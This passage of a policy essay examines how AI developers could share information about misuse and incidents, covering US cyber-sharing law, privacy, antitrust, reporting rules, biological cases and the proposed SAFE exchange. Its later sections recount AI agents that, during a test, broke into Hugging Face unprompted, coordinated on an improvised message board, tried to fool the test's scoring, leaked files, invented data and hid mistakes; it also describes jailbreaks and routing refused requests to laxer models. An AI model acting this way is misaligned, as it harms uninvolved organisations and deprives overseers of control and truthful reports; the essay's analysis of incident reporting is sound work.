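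However, the ban alone would not be enough for the address to be protected. If the developer closed an account because its owner wrote fake love letters to pensioners, the owner's address would not identify a threat to any computer system. The same goes for the address of someone banned only for breaking the consumer terms of service, for instance by sharing a password with a friend. A list of banned users' addresses would therefore mix protected and unprotected information, and the developer would have to sort it by the reason for each ban before sending it.

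Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the Act seems to depend on which safeguard it defeats. The Act's definition covers any attribute of software or of a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, and DHS and DOJ note that it does not require harm to a system. A security control is a measure that protects an information system or its information. A safeguard that stops an AI agent from revealing a company's passwords fits that description. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a safeguard that stops a model from writing ransomware also fits, because it protects computers, though they belong to other people. A safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen does not seem to fit, because it does not protect a computer.

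Many jailbreaks work on all three safeguards. A developer might then describe such a jailbreak as a way to get malware and share it for that reason, even if its investigators worried more about biology. This argument is reasonable when the cyber risk is real. CISA evidently wants such information, because it asks partners in its checklist to include an adversarial prompt and the response that shows the attack worked. But CISA's request does not settle whether a court would dismiss a lawsuit over the sharing.

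Some information in conversations about malware clearly qualifies. DHS and DOJ list malware among their examples, including malware that nobody has run yet, so the developer does not have to wait for an attack. It could share the code, the address the code was meant to contact and the method of entry that the user described. The definition of a threat covers actions that "may result" in an attack, which helps when the user has not chosen a victim.

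It is more doubtful that the Act covers sharing a full conversation. DHS and DOJ warn that the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive would probably fall outside the Act, although the indicators on it would qualify. A long conversation is similar, because it may mix questions about malware with private matters such as a divorce. The guidance also calls for particular care with text that users write, because it is more likely to contain health, financial or other sensitive details. Some conversations may describe no threat at all. A novelist or student who asks how ransomware works is usually engaged in protected speech, but the transcript may look the same as that of a criminal who is just starting to learn.

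An investigator at another developer would often want the parts that a careful lawyer would remove. Each of GTG-1002's requests looked innocent on its own, and the pattern emerged only from many of them together. The sharing developer's best argument for including long extracts would probably be that the whole sequence was "necessary to describe" how the attackers got past Claude's safeguards, but it would have to make that argument separately for each case.

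The pathogen questions do not meet the law's definitions. A user who asks how to make a virus more contagious does not threaten the confidentiality or integrity of any computer, and a developer that warns others about the user is not acting for a cybersecurity purpose. An agency that has received a valid cyber indicator may use it to prevent an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, but the law does not protect a company whose only information is about the weapon.

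DHS and DOJ stress that sharing outside the Act is not unlawful in itself and may be protected under other laws. But the developer would have to look for that protection while deciding whether the user was a danger.

If a developer followed the Act's rules but mistakenly shared an innocent tester's address as an attacker's, a US court would probably have to dismiss the tester's lawsuit over the sharing. Widening the Act's definitions would extend that immunity to more mistakes.

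### Antitrust law and lists of customers

Antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices, dividing up customers or jointly refusing to deal with someone. Companies may share information if doing so does not harm competition, but it is often unclear which exchanges are legal, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

The antitrust risk of sharing information about cyber threats was modest even before 2015. The Justice Department reviewed a proposed sharing programme in 2000, and in 2014 it said jointly with the Federal Trade Commission that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The 2015 Act then exempted such sharing from antitrust law, along with helping another company to investigate or stop an attack. But DHS and the Justice Department point out that the Act does not authorise boycotts or exchanges of prices, costs, customer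 lists or competitive plans.

AI developers would come close to two of those limits. A file of suspected attackers is also a list of former customers, and if six companies close the same person's accounts on the same day, it may look like a boycott. The developers can manage both risks by sharing only individual cases with a stated link to an attack, leaving out how much each customer spent, and each deciding for itself whether to close an account. The Lantern programme already leaves that decision to each company to protect users, and the same rule would make it harder to argue that AI developers had agreed to shut somebody out.

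Illicit distillation is a harder case because the suspected attacker is also a competitor. If three American developers compare records and all cut off a Chinese company that is training a cheaper model, they may be stopping a fraud, but they are also jointly denying a rival access to their models. To recognise distillation, they need to compare request volumes, request timing and payment methods, and some of that information could reveal how much business each developer does.

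The Act's exemption may not cover this exchange. A distiller that uses thousands of fake accounts has arguably done more than breach the terms of service, and a business contract may not be a "consumer" agreement. But the developers would still have to show a threat to a system's confidentiality, integrity, security or availability, and the distiller mostly receives answers that the service gives to any paying user. Daniel told Roll Call that one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he thought the Act should "absolutely" have new definitions for things like distillation attacks.

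The developers could ask the Justice Department to review a detailed plan, as the sharing group did in 2000. A favourable answer would reassure them about federal prosecutors but would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. In June, Meserole asked Congress for guidance on antitrust and distillation. A law could remove more of the risk than guidance can.

Antitrust risk arises whenever rivals exchange information, so it is a poor argument for creating another institution. A channel run by developers carries the most risk because all its members compete. An ISAC or an agency could reduce the risk by receiving each company's records separately and telling the others only about matches, as long as rules were already in place to keep business information out.

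### Privacy limits on users' conversations

When the 2015 Act does not apply, the most important US privacy law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It restricts what companies that carry or store the public's communications may disclose voluntarily. They generally may not give the contents to anyone, but exceptions include disclosures made with the user's consent or to protect the company's own rights or property. They may also give information to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

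The 1986 law treats records about a customer, such as a name or payment card, differently. A company may generally give those to another private company but not to the government, unless an exception applies or officials have the necessary legal order. So an AI developer might lawfully tell a competitor who a suspect is but need an exception or a legal order to tell CISA. The rule exists to protect people from the state, but it also makes sharing account signals legally easier through a developers' channel than through a government body.

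How far this law covers conversations with AI models is not settled. Congress wrote it with email and data storage in mind. An email provider passes a user's messages on to other people, but a chatbot provider's own system receives the messages and answers them. A cautious developer will assume that the law may apply and ask for users' consent in its terms. Developers must also keep the promises in their privacy policies, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice.

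The emergency exception is the most useful part of the law for the pathogen questions. If a user had written that he had the organism and would release it on Saturday, the developer could tell the FBI at once. If he had only asked increasingly specific questions over several months, the developer might find it hard to call that an emergency. The exception also does not cover disclosures to other companies.

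European law has no equivalent of the 2015 Act's override. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer needs a legal basis for sharing personal data, which often includes internet addresses. The most likely basis is a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the user's rights. The regulation recognises network security and fraud prevention as such interests, but the developer must share no more than necessary. The EU's cyber-security directive, NIS2, requires member states to let organisations voluntarily exchange indicators, techniques and information about attackers, but these exchanges must also comply with the GDPR.

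A file that identifies a European user as a suspected criminal faces further limits. The GDPR restricts private companies' use of data about criminal offences unless national or EU law authorises it. Users usually have a right to see and correct the data a company holds about them, and they can contest some fully automated decisions, which could include bans. Sending the file to the United States requires another legal basis. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and immunity in an American court would not prevent such a fine.

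The Act's requirements and European law therefore both favour sharing technical details widely but withholding names and conversations until a person has reviewed the case. Sending suspects' names only from an intelligence agency to the developer would also avoid most of the difficulty with the 1986 law, but the difficulty would return if the developer wanted to send information back.

### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

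The 2015 Act protects specific pieces of information, but people planning a joint defence also need to discuss more than indicators. A utility's security chief might want to tell officials and competitors that the whole sector relies on one vulnerable supplier, or that her own company would take a month to replace its pumps. For years, officials and companies had such conversations in councils under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC).

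The Department of Homeland Security dissolved CIPAC in March 2025. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that participants lost liability protections that had let executives discuss incidents in a group without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. ANCHOR-CI, the department's replacement, set up fifteen months later, restores the meetings but not those protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

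The 2015 Act fills only part of the gap. If the security chief mentioned an attacker's server address in a meeting, the address would count as an indicator, but her remark about the pumps might not. Even sharing the address might not be protected from liability if federal officials were in the room and she had not first submitted it through the department's process.

One of the four types of ANCHOR-CI council that Edwards lists could suit AI developers, because it is for industries that span several sectors or don't fit the traditional ones. Developers could form such a council without waiting for the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure. Other councils bring together several sectors to discuss common threats. The framework has an initial term of two years, which the homeland security secretary can extend.

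This is encouraging for people who want to use existing channels, since a forum already exists and AI developers can join it. But an AI developer has more to fear from a frank discussion than most participants, because the subject may be a crime that a customer committed with its product. Restoring the old protections would probably do more to get developers to talk than setting up another council.

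### What developers and victims must report

Governments can also require companies to report. Four sets of rules are relevant, but only one plausibly requires an AI developer to report a cyber attack by one of its users before the damage becomes catastrophic.

| Rule | What companies must report | To whom and by when | Does it cover ordinary misuse? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as catastrophic harm, or a loss of control that causes death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
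| New York's RAISE Act | Similar safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; within 2 to 15 days under the code | Only if it leads to serious harm | Duty since August 2025; the Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 |
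| US CIRCIA rule | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | CISA, within 72 hours for incidents and 24 hours for payments | The victim reports the attack, not the AI developer | Proposed in April 2024; CISA later moved its target for a final rule to May 2026 |

California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The other reportable incidents are tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. GTG-1002 broke into a handful of organisations and stole data, but nothing Anthropic has published suggests harm on that scale. Anthropic would probably not have had to report the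 campaign even if SB 53 had been in force at the time.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers much less time to report than California does, but the shorter deadline does not help a hospital if developers do not have to report the event that threatens it.

The European rules go further. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyber-security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category expressly includes cyber attacks,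 so a developer could have to report a campaign like GTG-1002's if the breaches were serious enough. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code, but Meta declined.

CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, would collect reports from the organizations that were attacked. A bank would tell CISA about a break-in, but it might not know that the attacker had used an AI model. An AI developer might have to report an attack on its own systems, but not a customer's attack on the bank. No company has a duty to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect, and CISA has missed the law's October 2025 deadline for issuing one.

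All these deadlines suit investigations better than warnings. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters took control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a report made at the five-day deadline, or even the 72-hour one, would come too late for that victim. The authorities that receive the reports also have no general duty to warn the next victim. California's emergency office, for example, is due to publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027.

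A developer also can't satisfy these laws by sharing voluntarily. DHS and DOJ say that sending indicators through DHS's process does not replace a report that a regulator requires. The Frontier Model Forum would keep voluntary sharing separate from required reporting, and the 2015 Act partly does so already by restricting how regulators use indicators that companies share with government. But that restriction doesn't remove a company's duty to report the same facts. It also doesn't protect a developer that shares information about a pathogen, because no agency would have to treat that information as a protected indicator.

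### The task force's discussion in November

The president's AI task force met on 12 November 2026 and considered reporting standards for AI developers and legal reassurance for infrastructure operators that disclose AI-powered attacks. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Emil Michael described progress on the standards, but that members only discussed options for reassuring the operators.

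EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that the task force adopted no rule and created no new legal protection. The task force probably could not create much protection by itself. Federal agencies can promise not to penalise a company that comes forward, but they cannot stop its customers or shareholders from suing. Only Congress can block such suits nationwide, and the existing protection was then a month from expiring.

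The discussion also treated the two groups differently, with relief from legal consequences proposed for infrastructure operators and reporting standards for developers. That may be fair, since the operators are victims and the developers sell the tool. But a developer that finds an attacker among its customers can choose whether to tell anyone, and its lawyers will notice that the proposed relief would not cover developers.

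### Amending the definitions

For cyber attacks, Congress could remove most of the doubt with a short amendment. It could expand the definition of a cyber threat indicator to include any method of defeating an AI model's safeguards against cyber misuse, and any use of a model to prepare an attack. The jailbreak and the relevant parts of the malware conversations would then clearly qualify. The duty to remove personal details would still apply, and the existing routes through ISACs and the Department of Homeland Security would remain available.

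Such an amendment would strengthen the case for existing channels, because developers could no longer argue that the law protects a bank's warning but not theirs. It would help the Frontier Model Forum just as much, since the Act also protects exchanges among competitors. It would weaken the legal argument for a new government body, at least for cyber threats. Distillation would need its own wording, with limits to stop developers using the exemption against a rival that has merely built a cheaper product.

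Daniel suggests extending the Act unchanged for a few years and updating it for AI during that time. This is sensible, because a dispute over new definitions could delay the renewal that everybody else needs. Congress would also need time to decide how much of a user's conversation to protect. Civil liberties groups opposed the 2015 Act because they thought it gave companies too much immunity for handing over personal information, and conversations with AI models contain far more of it than firewall logs do.

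The same amendment would not cover the pathogen questions, or fraud and propaganda that involve no attack on a computer. Congress could try to broaden "cybersecurity purpose" to include protecting human life, but the information would then go to the wrong agencies. The Act names seven departments and offices that automatically receive what companies submit through the real-time system. They include the Treasury and the Defense Department, but not the Department of Health and Human Services. CISA's playbook for AI incidents also excludes risks to human life and health, which it leaves to companies' own procedures.

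## Whether a cyber channel can carry biological misuse and incidents caused by AI agents

Even if Congress protected developers that reported a user's questions about a pathogen, CISA could do little with the reports, because its analysts and the ISACs' members defend computer networks. Supporters of existing channels mostly assume that misuse of a model ends in an attack on a computer, but a model can also be misused for work that could help someone make a biological weapon. The assumption also causes problems when an AI agent breaks into a system nobody told it to attack, since there may be no criminal to warn others about.

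### Fraud and arms buying

Cyber channels can carry warnings about misuse other than hacking. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April. The studio didn't need to hack anything, but Anthropic could still publish its domains, a server address and the apps' technical names. Anthropic also told Apple and Google how the studio had deceived their app reviewers, and alerted the other AI developers whose models the studio used. A bank's fraud team could use a warning like this almost as easily as one about malware.

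Another customer used Claude to buy goods for Russian government and defence clients despite European trade controls. Each request, such as asking a supplier for a price, looked ordinary. A developer can report such a case to one of the government offices that already enforce trade controls, whereas an ISAC would be the wrong recipient.

"Non-cyber misuse" is therefore too broad a category to justify a new channel. Sharing reports of biological misuse is harder because developers see few cases, can rarely tell what the user intends, and may spread dangerous knowledge by describing what they saw.

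### Anthropic's five biological cases

To its knowledge, Anthropic was the first company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons. In May 2026, one of its safety filters blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

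Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location. It also shared its findings with the affected AI developers and government authorities, but the platform's operator was back within days.

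The other four cases are less clear. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic thinks the help was mostly clerical. Someone else used a resold account to draft a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. Two more researchers worked on toxins in state-supported programmes with largely medical aims, and one told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

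Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It banned the accounts in the toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, which isn't evidence of biological misuse. David Stiefel, a biosecurity director, argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that the report documents dangerous activities people have already attempted. That slightly overstates the evidence, but he is right that real cases improve a debate that has relied on hypothetical ones. He also warns against overreacting.

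Cases of biological misuse are rare. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Over a year, it studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. The two counts measure different things, but investigators have fewer biological examples to learn from. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, October 2026) still treated a major biological, chemical or cyber attack by terrorists using AI as a future event.

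An ISAC's warnings are useful because attackers reuse their methods, but a biological misuse project may appear only once, at one developer, with no second victim to warn.

### Dangerous detail and secret intelligence

As with a jailbreak, the detail that would help another developer recognise a dangerous biological request may also help someone do the dangerous work it describes. A vaguer description is safer, but the recipient may not know what to look for.

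Anthropic withheld the institutions, the countries and much of the technical detail in the biological cases, partly to protect the scientists. It also published no indicators for these cases, so other companies can't search their records for the same people. Developers could still share a good deal privately without including the biological details. In the grant case, another developer would mainly need the platform's payment details and network addresses to find the platform's accounts.

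A developer often can't judge a user's intent from the conversation alone. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have described their work honestly to a chatbot without revealing its purpose. An intelligence agency might know what the research was for. Hersman argues that most knowledge of how hostile states pursue such weapons is highly classified, so neither an ISAC nor a group of AI developers could supply that information.

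Governments could learn from developers too. Anthropic says its users accidentally reveal secrets that governments would not otherwise see, and that early warning gives governments time for diplomacy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement.

### Who could act on a biological warning

| Recipient | What it could do | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Other AI developers | Find linked accounts and adjust their filters | Account signals and a general description of the subject |
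| DNA synthesis firms, which make genetic material to order | Look more closely at a customer's orders | The customer's name or delivery address |
| Health agencies | Judge how dangerous the work is and prepare for an outbreak | Technical details and the place |
| Police and intelligence agencies | Investigate the person and check secret sources | The user's identity and the evidence |

Few of these organisations belong to a cyber-security ISAC. Biotechnology companies have had their own ISAC since 2021, but it exists mainly to protect their computers and equipment.

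Some channels for reporting biological suspicions are older than frontier models. US guidance from 2010 told DNA synthesis firms to contact the FBI if they could not resolve their concerns about an order, and identified the specialist in each field office to call. An AI developer can call the same person. But a call works best when one company has enough evidence to be worried. If an AI developer has seen only part of a project and a synthesis firm has received an odd order, neither may think its own evidence justifies a call.

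Mistakes could do serious harm in biology too. If a scientist's name were shared by mistake, a synthesis firm might refuse to supply a laboratory working on a vaccine. Lantern's rule that a match only justifies a closer look would be at least as important here. Developers could also ask health agencies and universities to confirm which researchers are legitimate. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its strongest biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users, which depend on this kind of information.

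### Hersman's claim and the Forum's channel

Hersman wrote in July that "cyber-tailored solutions" would not address the most sensitive kinds of AI misuse. She argued that government and industry have well-developed ways to share unclassified information about cyber attacks but no established mechanism for biology. She expects the need for one to grow, and cites a 2025 test in which frontier models outscored 94% of expert virologists. That test measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

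The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already covers biological threats, but when the Forum reported in February on what its members had shared, it gave no specifically biological example. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of the agreement's use unclear, and they remain unclear for biology.

The reply also doesn't address part of Hersman's point, because the agreement covers sharing among six companies and she is concerned with sharing between companies and government. The Frontier Model Forum's May issue brief describes how a developer might voluntarily brief an agency on a new capability or an emerging threat. Developers can already do this informally, but it gives the agency no regular way to share what it knows in return.

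Anthropic's grant case supports each side in part. Anthropic warned other developers and several authorities without a fusion center, so a large company with good contacts can already get a warning out. The operator then returned and tested his software to make sure it sent sensitive requests to more permissive models instead of Claude. Better sharing would not have solved that problem unless the developers of those models had also tightened their safeguards. Hersman most wants to create an exchange in which governments also give companies useful information, but Anthropic didn't report whether any government did so.

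Her claim is therefore convincing for classified intelligence and much weaker for account signals, which developers can exchange among themselves.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face knew, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. The dates below, taken mostly from OpenAI's technical report, are the main points at which someone learned something about the incident.

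| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5–6 July | Responders find that agents have compromised an internal server; OpenAI reports the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog |
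| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, which took place mainly from 11 to 13 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials in its agents' files, and the companies realise they are investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first. It said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know which model had powered the attack. Four days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI compared credentials. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used.

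The case was solved with these ordinary indicators, which Hugging Face had not published in its notice. If it had sent the server's name to AI developers on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised it at once and stopped the tests before 19 July, when agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems. An ISAC that included both companies could have carried the message, but the Frontier Model Forum's channel could not, because Hugging Face is not a member.

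Hugging Face also needed help that no indicator could provide. Its investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but safeguards blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They used an open model on their own computers instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders (OpenAI, 2026). It also promised to keep notifying other affected services, after finding that agents in the incident had used exposed login details for four accounts on other services.

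The right people learned of the software flaw quickly, since JFrog heard about it the day after responders found the compromised server. But OpenAI didn't tell outsiders that its agents were working together and attacking the systems around them. Its incident leaders had not understood why the message board mattered, so they would have had nothing to share about it even through an excellent channel. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

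### Nothing to patch and nobody to name

JFrog and Hugging Face both had flaws to fix, and Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* describes the techniques as largely familiar. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs therefore overstated the case a little in telling Muncaster that there is "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish" when a model uses access it should not have reached. But a repair closes only one route, and another agent with the same tendencies may find a different one.

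There was also no attacker for other companies to look out for. OpenAI stopped running the model mainly responsible by 25 July, so a bank that added the agents' addresses to its firewall would have been blocking agents that were no longer running. The police had a complaint but no obvious suspect. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint.

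A signature is hard to write because agents don't behave the same way each time. Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its own systems on 28 July. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. The institute traced 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

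Other developers can use an account of the conditions in which agents misbehave. OpenAI reported that its agents misbehaved most when they had a lot of time for tasks that might be impossible. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22%. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses with its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them.

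The British institute blamed some of the same conditions, including nearly impossible tasks and agents that were more persistent than it expected. By 8 May, OpenAI had already seen an agent respond to an impossible task by attacking a server. We can't know whether hearing about that would have led the institute to change its test, but its staff would have wanted to know. The institute published an account in about a week, with advice for other testers on internet access, live monitoring and test design.

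OpenAI did not publish its full report until 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published an independent analysis the same day. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account of the missed alerts. OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents, which another developer would need to repeat the experiment.

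A good report on an incident caused by an AI agent takes longer to produce than a warning about malware. METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned and whether their training caused the behaviour. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, and suggests starting with a narrower investigation to provide the basic facts.

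Developers don't always volunteer even those. On 4 September, outside researchers described roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, and adds that the episode did not fit neatly into the European code's categories of security breach or serious harm.

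OpenAI then published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, and disclosed six more incidents. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) says that agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes. Reporting laws would not reliably have revealed such cases. California officials said even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify European authorities, but European rules do not require developers to share the lessons with each other.

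### The SAFE proposal

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is meant to fill this gap. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including NVIDIA, Hugging Face, Cisco, Red Hat and CrowdStrike, drafted the proposal. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for public comment on 4 August. Members would report incidents and near misses to SAFE in confidence. Its analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls, which might include reusable tests and detection rules. The drafters want independent governance so that no company can control the findings.

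The draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) is fairly demanding. A member would have to report an AI system that entered another organisation's systems without authorisation, even if the agent had mistaken the target for a simulation. The member would also have to warn affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90 days. It would have to keep the prompts and the record of the agent's actions. Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control.

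The four-day limit would not have hurried OpenAI once it understood what had happened, because it told the public the next day. Near-miss reports might have made more difference. If the limit had run from the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report to SAFE by 2 July, nine days before its agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. But members would have to report only certain near misses, and OpenAI's on-call staff had not thought this one serious enough to stop the test.

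SAFE is still a proposal, listed as a current request for comments in the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when Cybersecurity Dive reported on the draft, although their models had caused the incidents that prompted it. An exchange without them could still collect reports from companies that use their agents, but it would miss incidents during development, which is when OpenAI's recent ones occurred.

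### The comparison with aviation

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1976. A crash in December 1974 shows why aviation needed it. A TWA airliner descended too soon on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

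OpenAI's early alerts resemble United's near miss, and the British institute was in something like TWA's position. The comparison is stronger because many organisations use the same few models, much as many airlines fly the same aircraft. A report on how Mythos 5 behaves in one company's test may help everyone else who runs the model.

SAFE differs from aviation reporting in several ways, starting with protection for those who report. Pilots and mechanics report to NASA, which can't punish them. The aviation regulator promises not to use their reports for enforcement, and it generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. SAFE has no such safe harbour. A senior security official at Nvidia told Axios that companies want to share anyway, but Nvidia risks less by sharing than a developer whose agents have broken into someone's network.

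Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year and removes the names, so readers can't tell which pilot made the mistake. Only a handful of companies test unreleased frontier models with large numbers of agents, so competitors could probably guess which one had sent a report. Developers may also have to search thousands of transcripts to discover a near miss, whereas a pilot who has nearly hit a mountain usually knows it.

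Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares the software that connects an agent to its tools with an aircraft's flight recorder. But accident investigators, who have legal powers to demand evidence, use flight recorders, whereas NASA's system doesn't handle accidents. SAFE would do the work of both the investigators and NASA's system, but without the investigators' legal powers. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the Hugging Face incident should end the idea that voluntary industry schemes can replace government oversight.

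GovAI would legally require developers to report near misses, require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, and test safe harbours to encourage candour. The Frontier Model Forum would keep near-miss reporting voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports a suggested compromise that would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and biological or similar threats, but leave near-miss reporting voluntary. That division is sensible for a start, because there is no agreed definition of a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* defines one as an event that could have caused harm but didn't, but acknowledges that this is not yet precise enough to use, and almost any failed action by an agent might qualify.

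### Separate channels for these cases only

Neither biological misuse nor incidents caused by AI agents justify moving all AI misuse into a new channel. The two don't belong in the same channel either, because as few people as possible should see the details of a biological case, while the lessons from an agent's misbehaviour are most useful if every company that runs agents can read them. A single body for all misuse would have to keep the two apart, and it would not improve ordinary warnings about ransomware.

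Biological threat sharing lacks a small, regular exchange between developers' investigators and officials who know both the science and the classified intelligence. An existing office could host it. Developers would keep sharing account signals with each other and bring in a synthesis firm or health agency only when a case required it.

After an agent incident, developers should send credentials, server names and software flaws through the channels that already carry them. Developers, testers and large users of agents need a separate exchange for information about how the agent behaved. SAFE could become that exchange if the leading developers joined. Its drafters should first say whether members must also report hackers who use agents deliberately. Otherwise, the rule that intent doesn't matter could bring in many cases that ISACs already handle.

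Anthropic and the US government could use the roughly 35 research efforts that Anthropic found to test whether the biological exchange is needed. Cleared officials would compare each effort with what their agencies know about the institution, and count how often the comparison changed Anthropic's judgement. A standing exchange would be worth its cost and privacy risks if the judgement changed in several cases. If it almost never changed, developers could manage with a telephone number and a few cleared employees.

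For incidents caused by AI agents, developers could give each other's test designers a set of unpublished near misses and ask what they would change. Unpublished cases would be a fairer test than the Hugging Face incident, because its outcome is now widely known. A year of SAFE reports would provide better evidence, since SAFE's analysts could count how often a member repeated a failure that another member had already reported. If members kept repeating reported failures, the exchange would need either better reports or the power to make companies act on them.
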